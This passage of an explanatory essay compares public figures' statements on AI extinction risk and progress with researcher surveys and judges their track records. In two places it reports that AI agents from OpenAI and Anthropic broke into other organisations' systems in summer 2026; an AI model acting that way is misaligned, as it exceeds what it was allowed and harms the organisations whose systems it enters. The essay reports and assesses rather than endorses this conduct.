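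Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and gave a figure of more than 10% within ten years. This is easier to reconcile with the surveys, although the ten-year limit makes it more alarming than a similar figure without one. Hubinger also called the risk from present models low, which Axios left out. Hinton's estimate in December 2024, a 10–20% chance of extinction within 30 years, is also above the typical researcher's 5%. But his level of concern is not unusual, since 38% of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

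Other public figures understate the danger. LeCun told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2024 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "complete B.S." Many specialists, including 43% in Field's survey, think people exaggerate these risks, but a median risk estimate of 5% is much too high to count as a dismissal. Trump's claim that the warnings concern "things that won't happen" is harder to defend, because agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had already broken into other organisations' systems when he made it.

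On some points, prominent scientists were ahead of their profession. Hinton and Bengio took part in the Beijing dialogue of March 2024, which proposed a red line against AI carrying out serious cyberattacks by itself. A few months later, only 4% of researchers in the University College London survey named alignment and control as their main worry about AI. The break-ins of summer 2026 made the scientists' concern look well founded, though they caused far less harm than the scientists had feared.

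Specialists also underestimated the speed of progress. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by about 2050. According to Axios, OpenAI announced a proof of one of those problems in September 2026. People who warned in 2023 that AI might advance much faster than most researchers expected were right about the speed, but this doesn't show whether they were right about extinction.

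Public figures who are right about one subject aren't necessarily reliable about another. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. A hospital that had followed this advice would now be short of radiologists. His forecast about reading images was too early but not foolish, while his recommendation ignored radiologists' other work. Hinton's knowledge of neural networks was a good reason to listen to his forecast, but a hospital manager would have been a better judge of the recommendation.
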